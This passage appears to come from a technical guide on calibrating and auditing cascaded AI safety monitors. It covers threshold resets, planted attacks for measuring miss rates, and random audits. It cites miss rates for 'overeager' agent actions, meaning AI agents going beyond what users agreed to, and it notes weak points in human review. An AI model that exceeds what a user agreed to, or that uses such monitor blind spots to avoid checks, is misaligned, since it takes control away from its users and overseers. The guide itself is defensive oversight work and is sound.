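Each time or compute budget needs its own threshold. If a calibrated monitor keeps its old threshold after a cut, it escalates fewer cases, and in a cascade the drop in slow checks would look like an improvement. The operator can reset the threshold so that the fast monitor escalates the same share of traffic as before. This requires no labels, because nearly all traffic is harmless, but the operator still needs labelled attacks to measure how many the fast monitor now misses. The Gemini results suggest testing short and long inputs separately.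 If a rule treats scores as probabilities, the operator also has to recalibrate them.

Operators should audit a random sample of confident "safe" verdicts, since the pipeline never checks these again, but such an audit can't measure the miss rate when harm is rare. In the cascade above, the fast monitor allows about 950,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. A random audit of 10,000 would find 0.1 harmful exchanges on average, or 0.3 if the catch rate fell from 90% to 70%. Planting 200 known attacks would make that drop much easier to detect, because the fast monitor would send about 140 of them to the second stage instead of 180.

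Random audits are still worth doing because planted attacks include only the kinds of harm the operator already knows about. The slow monitor can read the sample first, so people examine only the cases where it disagrees with the fast one. With a 1% false positive rate, that is about 100 cases in 10,000. These reviewers need time to investigate, because Anthropic's testers caught little when they approved requests one after another in the middle of other work.

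Extra reasoning should go where it improves verdicts. An operator can find those places by running labelled cases with and without reasoning and counting, for each type of case, the mistakes that reasoning fixes and introduces. In auto mode, reasoning was worth using on flagged actions because it fixed most of the filter's false alarms. Using it on every action would take about 12 times as much reasoning and could recover at most the 6.6% of overeager actions that the filter missed. The reasoning stage itself missed about 10% of overeager actions, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. In those cases, asking the user a specific question would probably help more than reasoning for longer.
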